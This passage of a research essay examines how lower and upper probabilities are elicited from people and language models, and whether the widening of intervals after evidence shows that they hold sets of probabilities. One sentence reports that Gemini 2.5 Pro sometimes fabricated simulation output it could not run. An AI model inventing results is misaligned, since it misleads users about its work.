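Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated intervals are a fair approximation in aggregate, though they can exaggerate imprecision when information is plentiful. The results are less encouraging for studying how evidence changes width, because with half the chips green, the median stated width was 0.50 whether subjects had seen 4 draws or 100. That looks more like a default answer than a response to evidence. Across subjects, the widths from the two methods were only weakly correlated (0.23).

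### Mixed bets

Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, uses the fact that people who dislike ambiguity like to hedge. You put a share x of a stake on an event and the rest on its opposite. The experimenter sets a number q, and your chance of winning a fixed prize is xq if the event happens and (1 − x)(1 − q) if it doesn't. Because only the chance of winning varies, it doesn't matter whether you value money linearly.

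Take heads after "match", with the interval [0.2, 0.8], and let q be 0.4.

| Stake | Chance if heads | Chance if tails | Lowest expected chance | Expected chance if heads is exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on heads | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| All on tails | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 60% on heads, 40% on tails | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A maximin agent splits the stake, while an agent with a single probability of 0.5 bets it all on tails. For an agent with a single distribution, splitting is never better than betting everything on one side, and it is equally good at only one value of q. A maximin agent splits whenever 1 − q lies inside its probability interval, so varying q reveals both bounds.

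The bounds are exact only for someone who follows maximin. Someone who has a second-order distribution and dislikes uncertainty about the chances will also split the stake, over a range that may be narrower than the range of probabilities they consider possible. Splitting at several odds therefore rules out ordinary expected-value reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the person has a set of probabilities or a second-order distribution over them. In a small laboratory study, Schmidt found the widest ranges for the ambiguous color in an Ellsberg urn, and almost equally wide ranges for the German stock market and for another participant's behavior in a game. The ranges for the urn narrowed after participants saw more draws.

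### Asking a language model for two numbers

*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to get lower and upper probabilities from language models. Its "verbalized" intervals are lower and upper probabilities that a model states in words when asked.

One prompt gives a language model a question with a list of possible answers and requests a lower and an upper probability for each. It defines the lower probability as "the smallest probability you consider plausible that the answer is correct" and the upper as the largest that the model considers defensible. The prompt also states that the lower probabilities must total no more than 1, and a program repeats the request until the reply meets this limit.

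The imprecision score is the largest width of any event, where an event is any group of answers. For a single answer, the score is the upper probability minus the lower. For a whole list, Yang and colleagues use a bound that is easier to compute, 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. If three answers have lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.3. The bound holds because a group's lower probability is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities, and its upper probability is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the other answers. The bound doesn't use the stated upper probabilities, so a model could state absurd ones without affecting the score.

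The main experiment gave GPT-5-mini a letter puzzle in which the experimenters controlled two kinds of uncertainty. A hidden rule moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes RNCCY. Each letter of the output may also turn into lower case at random. The model sees worked examples and has to transform a new word. More examples help it find the rule, but however many it sees, it can't predict which letters will be lower case next time. Any mixture of upper and lower case counts as correct.

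In the first test, the model always saw 80 examples while the noise, meaning the chance of a lower-case letter, rose from 0 to 0.5. The usual measure of uncertainty, 1 minus the model's stated confidence, rose steadily with the noise, while the width of the verbalized interval stayed roughly flat. In the second test, the noise stayed at 0.25 while the number of examples rose from 0 to 80, with 25 runs at each number. The interval's width fell along with the error rate, but the usual measure remained high.

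These results count against the idea that the model states a wide range whenever a task looks messy. The interval width varied with missing knowledge and not with noise that no knowledge could remove. But a second-order distribution over possible rules would behave the same way, since examples concentrate it and random capitals don't spread it out. The experiment also covers only helpful evidence that narrows intervals, with no case in which evidence should widen an interval, let alone one in which every possible report should widen it.

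### Question answering and the maximin rule

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the interval for a model's own answer could be used to detect mistakes. They ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions, where each question had one correct answer. They sampled 200 questions per set and repeated the experiment five times. Each number below is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

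| Model | Questions | Plain confidence | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | MAQA, unambiguous part | 0.758 | 0.771 |
| GPT-5 | AmbigQA, unambiguous part | 0.776 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MAQA, unambiguous part | 0.689 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AmbigQA, unambiguous part | 0.669 | 0.713 |

Interval width had the best average rank of the ten methods compared. Its improvement over plain confidence was larger than the variation between repeated runs for Gemini, but smaller for GPT-5. The best method for GPT-5 on all three sets was to ask for a single probability five times and take the spread of the replies, so a range can be a useful warning sign even when no individual reply contains one.

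They also asked which decision rule best predicts the answer a model chooses. Maximin predicts the answer with the highest lower probability, and maximax predicts the one with the highest upper probability. They compared these with two other rules, choosing the answer with the highest single probability and maximizing expected value over several interpretations of the question. On AmbigQA, maximin matched the models' choices most often.

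This is weaker support for maximin than it may seem. When one answer has both the highest lower and the highest upper probability, every rule based on the interval selects it, and so does ranking answers by the midpoints of their intervals. The comparison with expected value changes both the decision rule and how the probabilities were obtained, so a better match could come from a better prompt. A model may also choose an answer first and then give it a high lower probability. A better test would use choices where maximin and expected value favor different options, such as the mixed bets above.

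### Coherence on request

When a program repeats a request until the reply is coherent, the coherence of the final replies is partly due to the program. Without such a check, language models can be far from coherent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, where only one option could be right. The average totals ranged from about 135% to 315% and were much higher when the model treated the answer as its own than when a user had supplied it.

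The check that Yang and colleagues use is also mild. It ensures that the lower probabilities could belong to some credal set, but it doesn't compare replies before and after evidence, so a model could pass it every time and still update in a way that no set of distributions allows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model makes approximately rational statements and understands the prompt as intended.

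### Bets without stakes

Hill's procedure and the mixed bets give people a reason to choose honestly, because one of their choices determines what they are paid. A language model receives no money, so telling it to imagine a payment tests how it plays the part of a bettor. The algebra still shows which probability interval would explain a consistent pattern of choices, but the model has no payment at stake that would make its choices more trustworthy than its stated probabilities.

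A model's choices can also imply different probabilities from those it states. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' stated probabilities, which stayed close to the correct Bayesian values. An experimenter who inferred the models' beliefs from their choices alone would have concluded that the images changed those beliefs.

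Attitudes also vary with the question. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) measured the risk attitudes of 29 models with a survey and with lotteries, and found no significant correlation between the two. Claude Opus 5, for example, expressed enthusiasm for whitewater rafting but preferred a certain payment to a gamble. This could be a problem for Hill's method, which assumes that the same attitude applies to both the urn and the event.

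Choice-based methods may suit some models better than others. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that conversational models' choices depended on the order of the options and on whether the problem described gains or losses, while reasoning models' choices depended on neither.

### Rewording and resampling

Most studies of the stability of a model's stated uncertainty measure a single confidence number. Small changes in wording have a limited effect on it. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two nearly equivalent ways on 100 questions, and the replies correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence changed the reported confidence more than rewording the request for an answer did, and that smaller models were less stable.

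Changing the response format matters more. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass when wrong answers lost points. It concludes that stated confidence depends on the format and isn't a stable quantity. Some models fail to give a usable reply. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), one paraphrase stopped Mistral-7B-Instruct from giving readable confidence values on almost every item in three of five datasets.

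Intervals are harder to measure than single numbers because a width depends on two replies and a change in width depends on four. Suppose each stated bound varies independently between requests with a standard deviation of 0.05. The width then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the difference between two widths has one of 0.10. Averaging 25 repetitions would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.02, which is small compared with the change of 0.6 that generalized Bayes predicts for the fair coin. Averaging would not reduce an error that the wording causes every time.

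Differences in wording can cause an error that bears directly on dilation. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same new information either as something "you learned" or as something that "someone said". Each model gave five estimates of a probability, with weights, before and after the information. In Google's Gemma 31B, the spread of the estimates shrank by 13% after "you learned" and grew by 8% after "someone said". Other models showed the same pattern. For two OpenAI models, asking for the five estimates without weights cut their spread in half.

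In the coin-and-proposition problem, the evidence comes from an informant, so part of any widening could be a reaction to hearsay, even if the prompt describes the informant as truthful. An experimenter could check this by presenting "match" as a fact, or by having the informant report something that shouldn't widen the interval.

Stated ranges may also be consistently too narrow or too wide. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models gave ranges meant to contain an unknown quantity 99% of the time, the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. These were confidence intervals for quantities, not lower and upper probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it suggests that comparing the widths of a model's ranges is safer than trusting any one width.

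### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

The strong preference for known urns in *Sparks of Rationality* doesn't seem to be ordinary caution about risk. The reasoning model Qwen3 came close to maximizing expected value when probabilities were known, but still clearly preferred the known urn. The model chose the known urn less often, especially at high stakes, when the researchers induced sadness by changing its internal activations, but slightly more often when they described sadness in the prompt. The description of the urns stayed the same, so these shifts are easier to explain as changes in attitude than in belief.

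Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted a statistical model to the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Ellsberg-style problems. The statistical model measures how closely choices follow expected value under a single probability distribution. Helzner points out that it can't test for ambiguity aversion because it assumes such a distribution. Even under that assumption, realistic numbers of choices provided little information about the underlying beliefs, because different combinations of beliefs and values fitted the choices almost equally well.

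A model that always prefers a half-red urn to an unknown one also reveals little about how wide its interval is. Suppose the experimenter reduces the share of red balls in the known urn, and the model switches to the unknown urn at 20%. If it also switches at 20% black when black is the winning color, its answers fit the interval [0, 1] with α = 0.8 and the interval [0.2, 0.8] with α = 1 equally well. The experimenter would need Hill's partly known urns to tell these two explanations apart.

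## A laboratory test of dilation in people

Economists have tested a close counterpart of the coin-and-proposition problem on people, with real payments. In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested whether people who dislike unknown odds value a bet less after hearing a message that may be true or false, and found that most did not. The figures below come from the 2019 draft, and their 2023 journal version reports the same pattern.

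### The bet and the message

Each subject first priced a bet that paid 20 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn had the color they chose. The urn held 50 balls of each of two colors, say red and blue. To price the bet, subjects marked the point on a list of sure amounts, rising from 0 to 20 dollars, where they began to prefer the money to the bet.

Subjects then priced a bet on another 50/50 urn after receiving a message. The computer drew a ball from the urn and a chip from a bag of 100 chips of two colors in unknown proportion. It then named the ball's color, correctly if the chip was one color and incorrectly if it was the other. Subjects knew this procedure but didn't see the chip. They clicked on the named color to acknowledge the message, chose a color to bet on, and priced the bet.

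A third question measured how subjects valued the message. They chose between betting for a prize of 20 dollars without the message and betting with it for a prize that varied from 15 to 25 dollars.

Subjects then answered the same three questions about urns with an unknown mix of colors, although some answered these first. Shishkin and Ortoleva classed a subject as ambiguity-averse if they priced the 50/50 bet clearly above the bet on the unknown urn, and as ambiguity-seeking if they priced it clearly below. Each question used new urns, bags and colors, so that subjects could not easily use one bet to hedge another. At the end, the computer picked one line of one question at random and paid it out.

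### The predicted fall in value

The ball corresponds to the coin, and "the message is true" corresponds to X. The message is "red" if the ball is red and the message is true, or if the ball is blue and the message is false, so "red" corresponds to "match" and "blue" to "differ".

Suppose your probability that the message is true lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and you value money linearly. Before the message, the bet is worth 10 dollars. After either message, the probabilities of red and blue both range from 0.2 to 0.8. If you follow maximin, the bet is now worth 4 dollars, whichever color you choose. If you judge bets by their highest expected value, as a strongly ambiguity-seeking person might, it is worth 16 dollars. If you were instead certain that the probability of a true message is 0.5, the bet would still be worth 10 dollars.

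An ambiguity-averse person who foresees the fall should also want to avoid the message. With the interval [0.2, 0.8], even a 25-dollar prize would be worth only 5 dollars after the message, so this person should refuse the message on every line of the list.

After the message, betting on the ball amounts to betting on the color of the chip. The bag had the same description as the unknown urn, so if subjects think about the two in the same way, the price of the bet should fall to that of a bet on the unknown urn. The predicted fall is then the price gap between the two kinds of urn, which had a median of 2.50 dollars among the ambiguity-averse subjects.

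Generalized Bayes and maximum likelihood make the same prediction here, as they do with the fair coin, so the experiment can't show which one a subject uses.

### What the subjects did

Ninety-one Princeton undergraduates took part. Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two who repeatedly gave answers that made no sense, such as preferring a bet that could pay at most 20 dollars over a guaranteed 20 dollars. The other 89 responded to the message about the 50/50 urn as follows.

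| | Ambiguity-averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Ambiguity-seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in price | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Mean change in price | −0.56 | +0.60 | +2.20 |
| Did not change their price | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Lowered it | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Raised it | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Gave the message no value | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| Gave it a negative value | 37% | 43% | 18% |

More than half of the ambiguity-averse subjects named exactly the same price before and after the message. The share rises to 69% if it includes subjects whose two prices differed by no more than the spacing of prices on the list could explain. The most ambiguity-averse subjects also did not lower their prices the most, once Shishkin and Ortoleva excluded two people who had priced the original 50/50 bet at 18.50 dollars.

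The 31% who lowered their price (11 people, against one in the neutral group) are harder to interpret. Dilation predicts this kind of difference, but both measurements use the price of the first 50/50 bet. Someone who set that price too high by mistake would appear to be ambiguity-averse and would also appear to lower their price after the message. Some of the 11 may be real cases of dilation, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Similarly, a first price set too low would put someone in the ambiguity-seeking group and make their price appear to rise.

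The negative values for the message are even weaker evidence. Neutral subjects, who should have been indifferent to the message, gave it a negative value slightly more often than ambiguity-averse subjects did. They may have wanted to avoid a more complicated question.

Complexity is unlikely to explain why prices did not fall as expected. Earlier research links dislike of complexity to ambiguity aversion, so the harder question should have lowered ambiguity-averse subjects' prices. The order of the questions made some difference. Among ambiguity-averse subjects who began with the 50/50 urns, 39% lowered their price and 52% left it unchanged.

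A tendency to trust the message could also hide a fall. If your probability that the message is true runs from 0.5 to 0.9, a bet on the named color is still worth 10 dollars at worst. Shishkin and Ortoleva's prediction assumes that subjects think the message might be false more often than true. In the neutral group, 11 members raised their price and only one lowered it, which gives some reason to suspect that they tended to trust the message.

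### Why the price might stay the same

The subjects may not have had a set of probabilities about the bag. Their reluctance to bet on unknown urns could come from a rule of thumb, such as the suspicion of rigged bets that Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe, and a bet on a visible 50/50 urn might not make them suspicious. Or they may have had a set but, like Kyburg, kept the known chance of 0.5. A second-order distribution doesn't explain the result by itself, because someone who has one and dislikes uncertainty about the chances should also lower their price now that the chance of winning depends on the unknown contents of the bag.

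Tossing a coin to choose a color would also keep the chance of winning at 0.5. But this works for the unknown urn too, so anyone who relied on it would have had no reason to price that urn lower and would not have counted as ambiguity-averse.

Hanany and Klibanoff's dynamically consistent rule explains more of the pattern. Under this rule, you choose the best complete plan before the message arrives and then carry it out. If your probability that the message is true is the interval [0.2, 0.8], the plans compare as follows.

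| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the same color after either message | 10 | 10 |
| Bet on the color that the message names | 4 | 16 |
| Bet on the other color | 4 | 16 |

An ambiguity-averse planner bets on the same color whatever the message, and the price stays at 10 dollars. An ambiguity-seeking planner chooses the color based on the message, and the price rises. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned its response to every line of the price list would switch from the bet to the money at 10 dollars, like the ambiguity-averse planner.

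There is evidence against this explanation too. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that two earlier experiments testing dynamic consistency against consequentialism, by Dominiak and colleagues and by Bleichrodt and colleagues, found more support for consequentialism. In addition, an ambiguity-seeking planner should be willing to pay for the message, but 65% of the ambiguity-seeking subjects gave it no value.

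### Updating by proxy

Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, designed a rule called proxy updating to prevent this kind of fall. They require that not all news can be bad, meaning that a bet worth at most c after every possible report must be worth at most c beforehand. Generalized Bayes and Dempster's rule violate this requirement. Proxy updating satisfies consequentialism, unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rule.

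In one example, someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be marked R or G. If it is R, they draw a second ball from urn I, and if it is G, from urn II. Each urn holds 12 balls, all red or green. Urn I has at least 4 red balls and at least 2 green, and urn II has at least 4 green and at least 2 red, so the colors of six balls in each urn are unknown. You see only the second ball and bet that the first was R.

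Under generalized Bayes, the probability of R goes from 1/2 to [1/3, 5/6] if the second ball is red and to [1/6, 2/3] if it is green. Both intervals contain 1/2, and a maximin agent lowers the value of the bet after either color. Proxy updating divides the probability of the six unknown balls equally between the two colors before conditioning. Urn I then counts as having 7 red and 5 green balls, and urn II as having 5 red and 7 green. The probability of R becomes 7/12 after a red ball and 5/12 after a green one, so one color raises the value of the bet and the other lowers it.

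In general, the rule starts from weights on groups of outcomes. When a report could split a group, the rule divides the group's weight between the possible reports in proportion to the number of outcomes that fit each report. It then applies Bayes' rule to the new weights.

Shishkin and Ortoleva see their results as strong support for this approach, but they can't apply the formula to their experiment because it requires all the weights to be zero or positive. The ball's color and the message each have an exact probability of 1/2, so a group with positive weight can't include both colors or both messages. It must consist of a single outcome, which would leave no uncertainty about how often the message is true. The theory also describes only ambiguity-averse agents, so it does not explain why ambiguity-seeking subjects raised their prices.

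### Ignoring news that can only hurt

Shishkin and Ortoleva also suggest that people decide whether to process a message before they update on it. Someone who sees that either message would make the bet look worse can disregard both, while someone who likes ambiguity has a reason to consider the message. This would explain the unchanged prices and the zero value that many ambiguity-averse subjects gave to the message, since nobody needs to pay to avoid a message they can ignore.

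The answers about unknown urns are some evidence that subjects didn't ignore messages in general. After a message about an unknown urn, 34% of the ambiguity-averse subjects raised their price, and 59% of the ambiguity-seeking ones lowered theirs. The update rules make no general prediction here. If the urn and the bag are independent, and the probabilities of red and of a true message each range over [0.2, 0.8], generalized Bayes widens the probability of red to [0.06, 0.94] after either message. But if the set has only two members, one that assigns 0.2 to red and 0.8 to a true message and another that swaps these values, the message "red" narrows the probability of red to exactly 0.5.

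Selective neglect and dynamic consistency predict the same prices for the 50/50 urn, but they describe different beliefs. A planner may believe that red now has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and still ask 10 dollars for the bet, while someone who never processed the message still believes the probability is 0.5. Shishkin and Ortoleva measured prices and did not ask for probabilities, so their result is stronger evidence about choices than about beliefs.

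### Other signals of unknown reliability

*An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity* (Wada and Kato, 2024) tested dilation with repeated draws from one urn whose mix of colors was unknown. In theory, ambiguity-averse people should value a bet on the second draw less than a bet on the first, whatever color came up first. In the main experiment, with 66 students, people who priced the unknown urn lower relative to a known one tended to raise their price after a draw, the opposite of the prediction. But both comparisons use the price they gave the unknown urn before the draw, and an error in that price would produce this reversal by itself.

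Wada and Kato also asked 41 people in a follow-up how the draws had affected them. One person said after the first draw that seeing the color had made the next one harder to predict, and nine said so after the second. This is one of the few signs that people may feel less certain after evidence even when their prices don't show it. But it is weak evidence that they hold a set of probabilities, because the experimenters filled this urn by a random procedure, and subjects could in principle have used that procedure to calculate the probability of each mixture.

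In other studies, the message is informative but people don't know how informative. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) examined people's attitudes toward uncertainty about what a signal means. Shishkin and Ortoleva report that, in an earlier version of that study, this uncertainty made people depart further from Bayesian updating. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) found that ambiguous wording had a significant effect on subjects who were good at Bayesian updating. Those who were ambiguity-averse reacted partly because they wanted to reduce ambiguity. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, subjects in an earlier version of this second study reacted much the same way when the reliability of a message had known odds as when it was ambiguous. If so, people's reactions to an ambiguous message don't show whether they hold a set of probabilities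 or a second-order distribution.

Yucheng Liang's *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (2025) compares sources of uncertain accuracy with sources of known, medium accuracy. Subjects reacted less to the uncertain sources, especially when the news was good. Maximin with generalized Bayes explains only part of this. It predicts a weaker reaction to good news, because people would treat the source as poor, but a stronger reaction to bad news, because they would treat the source as excellent. Liang therefore explains the results by combining aversion to uncertain accuracy with a general insensitivity to it.

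Some people's updating seems closer to maximum likelihood. In *Weighting Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave participants competing explanations of the same data, and the most common response was to rely entirely on the one that fitted best. Participants often became more certain of a conclusion whatever the data were, much as maximum likelihood raises the probability of heads on the 0.6 coin after either report.

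Kops and Pasichnichenko, in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (2023), found that information can have negative value, meaning that people prefer not to receive it, when it makes hedging against ambiguity impossible. They also found that the value of information is related to ambiguity aversion. They could not reproduce the negative value with information of ambiguous reliability, which agrees with Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, where participants showed only weak demand for avoiding messages.

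People also don't usually disregard a source just because they know little about it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI system said which side of 21 was more likely. Only some participants were given details of the system's accuracy. In both groups, answers moved toward the recommendation on average, most when it contradicted a confident opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Participants presumably expected the AI to be right more often than wrong, whereas Shishkin and Ortoleva's subjects had no such reason to trust the message. Kovach and colleagues asked for a single probability each time, so a participant whose range of probabilities widened around the same midpoint could have given the same answer before and after the recommendation.

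## Which internal states could produce a widening interval

Suppose a language model puts the probability of heads at 0.6 before the informant speaks and at "0.27 to 0.86" afterwards, whichever word the informant uses. A credal set updated by the generalized Bayes rule gives exactly these numbers for the 0.6 coin. The model may represent its belief as a set, but its answers support that explanation over another only if the other makes those answers less likely. Several other explanations also predict widening, and one of them predicts the same numbers.

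### A precise believer with the same interval

Take a believer with a second-order distribution that spreads its weight evenly over every value of q, the probability of X, from 0.2 to 0.8. For a single bet on the coin, only the average of q matters, and the average is 0.5. So

P(match) = 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

P(heads | match) = (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

The calculation for "differ" also gives 0.6. This believer is an ordinary precise Bayesian, and neither report changes its probability for heads.

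If the same believer is asked for the smallest and largest probability of heads that it finds plausible, it can work out the probability of heads under each candidate value of q and give the extremes. Before the report, every candidate gives 0.6. After "match", the candidates give 0.6q/(0.4 + 0.2q), which runs from 0.27 to 0.86, and after "differ" they cover the same range. The believer therefore answers [0.27, 0.86] in both cases. This matches the generalized Bayes interval because the believer has conditioned the same candidates and taken the same extremes. In their prompt, Yang and colleagues ask for the smallest "plausible" and largest "defensible" probability, which a believer with a second-order distribution can give as easily as one with a credal set.

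A believer who trims the extremes and reports a central 90% range would give [0.31, 0.84]. An experimenter would have to measure each bound to within a few hundredths to distinguish this interval from [0.27, 0.86].

The two kinds of believer differ in what they will pay and in whether the weights on q matter. Suppose the second-order distribution still covers 0.2 to 0.8 but leans high, so that q averages 0.7. "Match" is then evidence for heads and raises its probability to 0.42/0.54, or 0.78, while "differ" lowers it to 0.18/0.46, or 0.39. The reported range does not change with the weights.

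| | Credal set, maximin | Second-order, average q = 0.5 | Second-order, average q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range reported after either word | [0.27, 0.86] | [0.27, 0.86] | [0.27, 0.86] |
| Buys a heads ticket after "match" at up to | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Issues a heads ticket after "match" from | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Buys a heads ticket after "differ" at up to | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Issues a heads ticket after "differ" from | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

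A gap between the two prices is not conclusive, because a believer with a second-order distribution may also dislike uncertainty about the chances. Suppose q is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal weight, and the believer penalizes spread by averaging the logarithms of a ticket's expected values. After "match" it would value a heads ticket at 0.52 and a tails ticket at 0.29. These values sum to less than 1, as they would for a maximin agent whose belief is a set. But if the weights shift to one sixth on 0.2 and five sixths on 0.8, the believer's value for the heads ticket rises to 0.73. The maximin agent values it at 0.27 in both cases, because its belief contains no weights. Sensitivity to weights therefore distinguishes the two better than a price gap does, though it is harder to observe than a price.

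A second-order distribution also affects predictions about more than one event. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) points out that predictions of whole sequences can reveal how a believer's weights are spread over candidate chances, while predictions of a single next outcome can't. Suppose a share q of the balls in an urn are red, and someone draws twice, replacing the ball in between. A believer certain that q is 0.5 gives two reds a probability of 0.25. One who spreads weight evenly over values of q from 0.2 to 0.8 gives two reds a probability of 0.28, because a first red makes higher values of q more likely. A credal set containing every q in that range gives the interval [0.04, 0.64].

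### Why a variance argument does not help

A theorem about single distributions seems to offer a way out. For any fixed quantity, the law of total variance says that

variance before the evidence = average variance after it + variance of the updated average.

The last term can't be negative, so the variance can't grow on average, though it can grow in one cell. If a disease has probability 0.1 and a test is right 90% of the time, a positive result raises the probability to 0.5 and the variance, p(1 − p), from 0.09 to 0.25. But a negative result lowers the variance to about 0.01. The variance of a fixed quantity under a single distribution can't grow after every possible result. A system whose uncertainty grows after both "match" and "differ" might therefore seem to have something other than a single distribution.

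The argument fails because the quantity whose spread grows isn't fixed. For the believer with q spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the variances are:

| Quantity | Before | After either report |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the coin landed heads (1 or 0) | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| q, the probability of X | 0.0300 | 0.0299 |
| The probability of heads according to each candidate q | 0 | 0.028 |

The first two quantities are fixed, and the law applies to them. The third is a different function of q at each stage. It is 0.6 for every q before the report, 0.6q/(0.4 + 0.2q) after "match", and 0.6(1 − q)/(0.6 − 0.2q) after "differ". The law doesn't cover changes in spread from one function to another.

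The believer's total uncertainty about the coin stays at 0.240. Before the report, all of it comes from the toss. Afterwards, 0.212 comes from chance within each candidate and 0.028 from not knowing which candidate is right. A precise Bayesian can therefore report being less sure of "the probability of heads" after either word without making a mistake or departing from a single distribution. If the experimenter instead asked about something fixed in advance, such as the share of red balls in an urn, a wider interval in every cell would count against a coherent single distribution.

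### Recall and calculation

A model may also widen its interval because its training data included discussions of dilation. Philosophers have published the coin-and-proposition problem many times, and Lyon treats dilation as something readers can look up, defining it in one sentence with three references. A model that learned the puzzle from such texts could repeat the accepted answer without having any belief about the coin.

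Errors can sometimes reveal that a model is recalling a published answer. Most published versions use a fair coin, for which the interval for heads becomes the same as the interval for X. A model that carried this answer over to the 0.6 coin would give [0.2, 0.8] instead of [0.27, 0.86]. Recall could equally prevent widening, since the same literature contains White's argument that the probability of heads should not change. The wording of the prompt might then determine which author's position a model follows.

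A model that gives the right numbers for an unfamiliar coin isn't repeating a memorized answer, but it may be calculating. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the two bounds, 0.12/0.44 and 0.48/0.56. Current models are good at such calculations if they can reason in writing before they answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, all the relevant probabilities, and the results of up to six simulated experiments. Another language model had made up the names, and the probabilities were random, so no training text could contain the answers. The models' probabilities were almost exact with written reasoning, but soon moved far from the correct ones without it. With written reasoning, one model, Gemma-4-31B, also chose its experiments well enough to match an exact Bayesian program. The remaining errors were mostly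 in arithmetic.

A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation, but sometimes fabricated the output when it couldn't run one. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to their Bayesian benchmark, which they had also computed by simulation. A model that can do this can also calculate the bounds of a credal set on request, or the answers given by Dempster's rule or the geometric rule.

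A defender of the inference could answer that the written reasoning is part of the system. If the model writes down two bounds and uses them to decide which bets to take, it has a set-valued representation, because it has a state that fixes a range without weights and guides its choices. I think that is right for as long as the text remains in use. But the set then exists because the prompt or the method called for one, which doesn't show whether the model holds beliefs this way when it hasn't been given such a task. What a model writes may also differ from what its internal activity encodes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures the two separately and finds that both can approximately follow Bayes' rule but drift away from it as an interaction grows longer.

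### Hedging

An informant who reports only whether two unrelated claims have the same truth value is unusual, and a respondent who finds the prompt confusing may widen the interval out of caution. This respondent will widen it whichever answer the informant gives, because both answers are equally confusing.

People do something similar with single probabilities. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues asked participants to judge which of two possibilities was true as a series of signals arrived. Participants knew how likely each signal was under each possibility. Some signals were equally likely under both, so these should not have changed anyone's judgment. One group read them as clues in a story about thefts in a small town, another saw them as white balls drawn from an urn, and a third read the theft story but received a message that there was no new information.

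| | Story clues | White balls | "No information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their answer | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average size of the change | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| People whose answers fit a rule of resetting to 0.5 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

Many participants moved to exactly 0.5, even when earlier signals had strongly favored one suspect. They behaved as if an uninformative clue had canceled the earlier ones. These resets almost disappeared in the group that received the plain message.

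Someone who answers with an interval could reset to a wide range around 0.5. With a fair coin and X at [0.2, 0.8], that would look just like dilation. With the 0.6 coin there would be a slight difference, because the generalized Bayes interval is centered at 0.565. These results concern people, and language models may not share the habit, though the effect of "someone said" on models' estimates in Jhang's experiment suggests they might. In principle, hedging should depend on how strange the prompt is, while dilation depends on the width of the interval for X.

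Difficulty can widen the interval, as strangeness can. Before the report, the probability of heads is given in the question. After the report, it has to be calculated, so a person with precise beliefs who can't do the calculation would give a wider interval after either word. Lyon points out that a person may also have both an indeterminate belief and poor access to it, in which case the width of the stated interval reflects both.

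### Noise

Some methods turn random variation between replies into interval width. Besides asking for two bounds, Yang and colleagues asked for a single probability several times, from different models or from repeated runs of one model, and used the lowest and highest replies as the interval. Before the report, every run can copy "0.6" from the prompt, so the replies agree. After the report, each run has to work out an answer, and the replies vary. If their standard deviation is 0.15, five runs will span 0.35 on average. The interval will then widen after either word, even if every run held a single probability.

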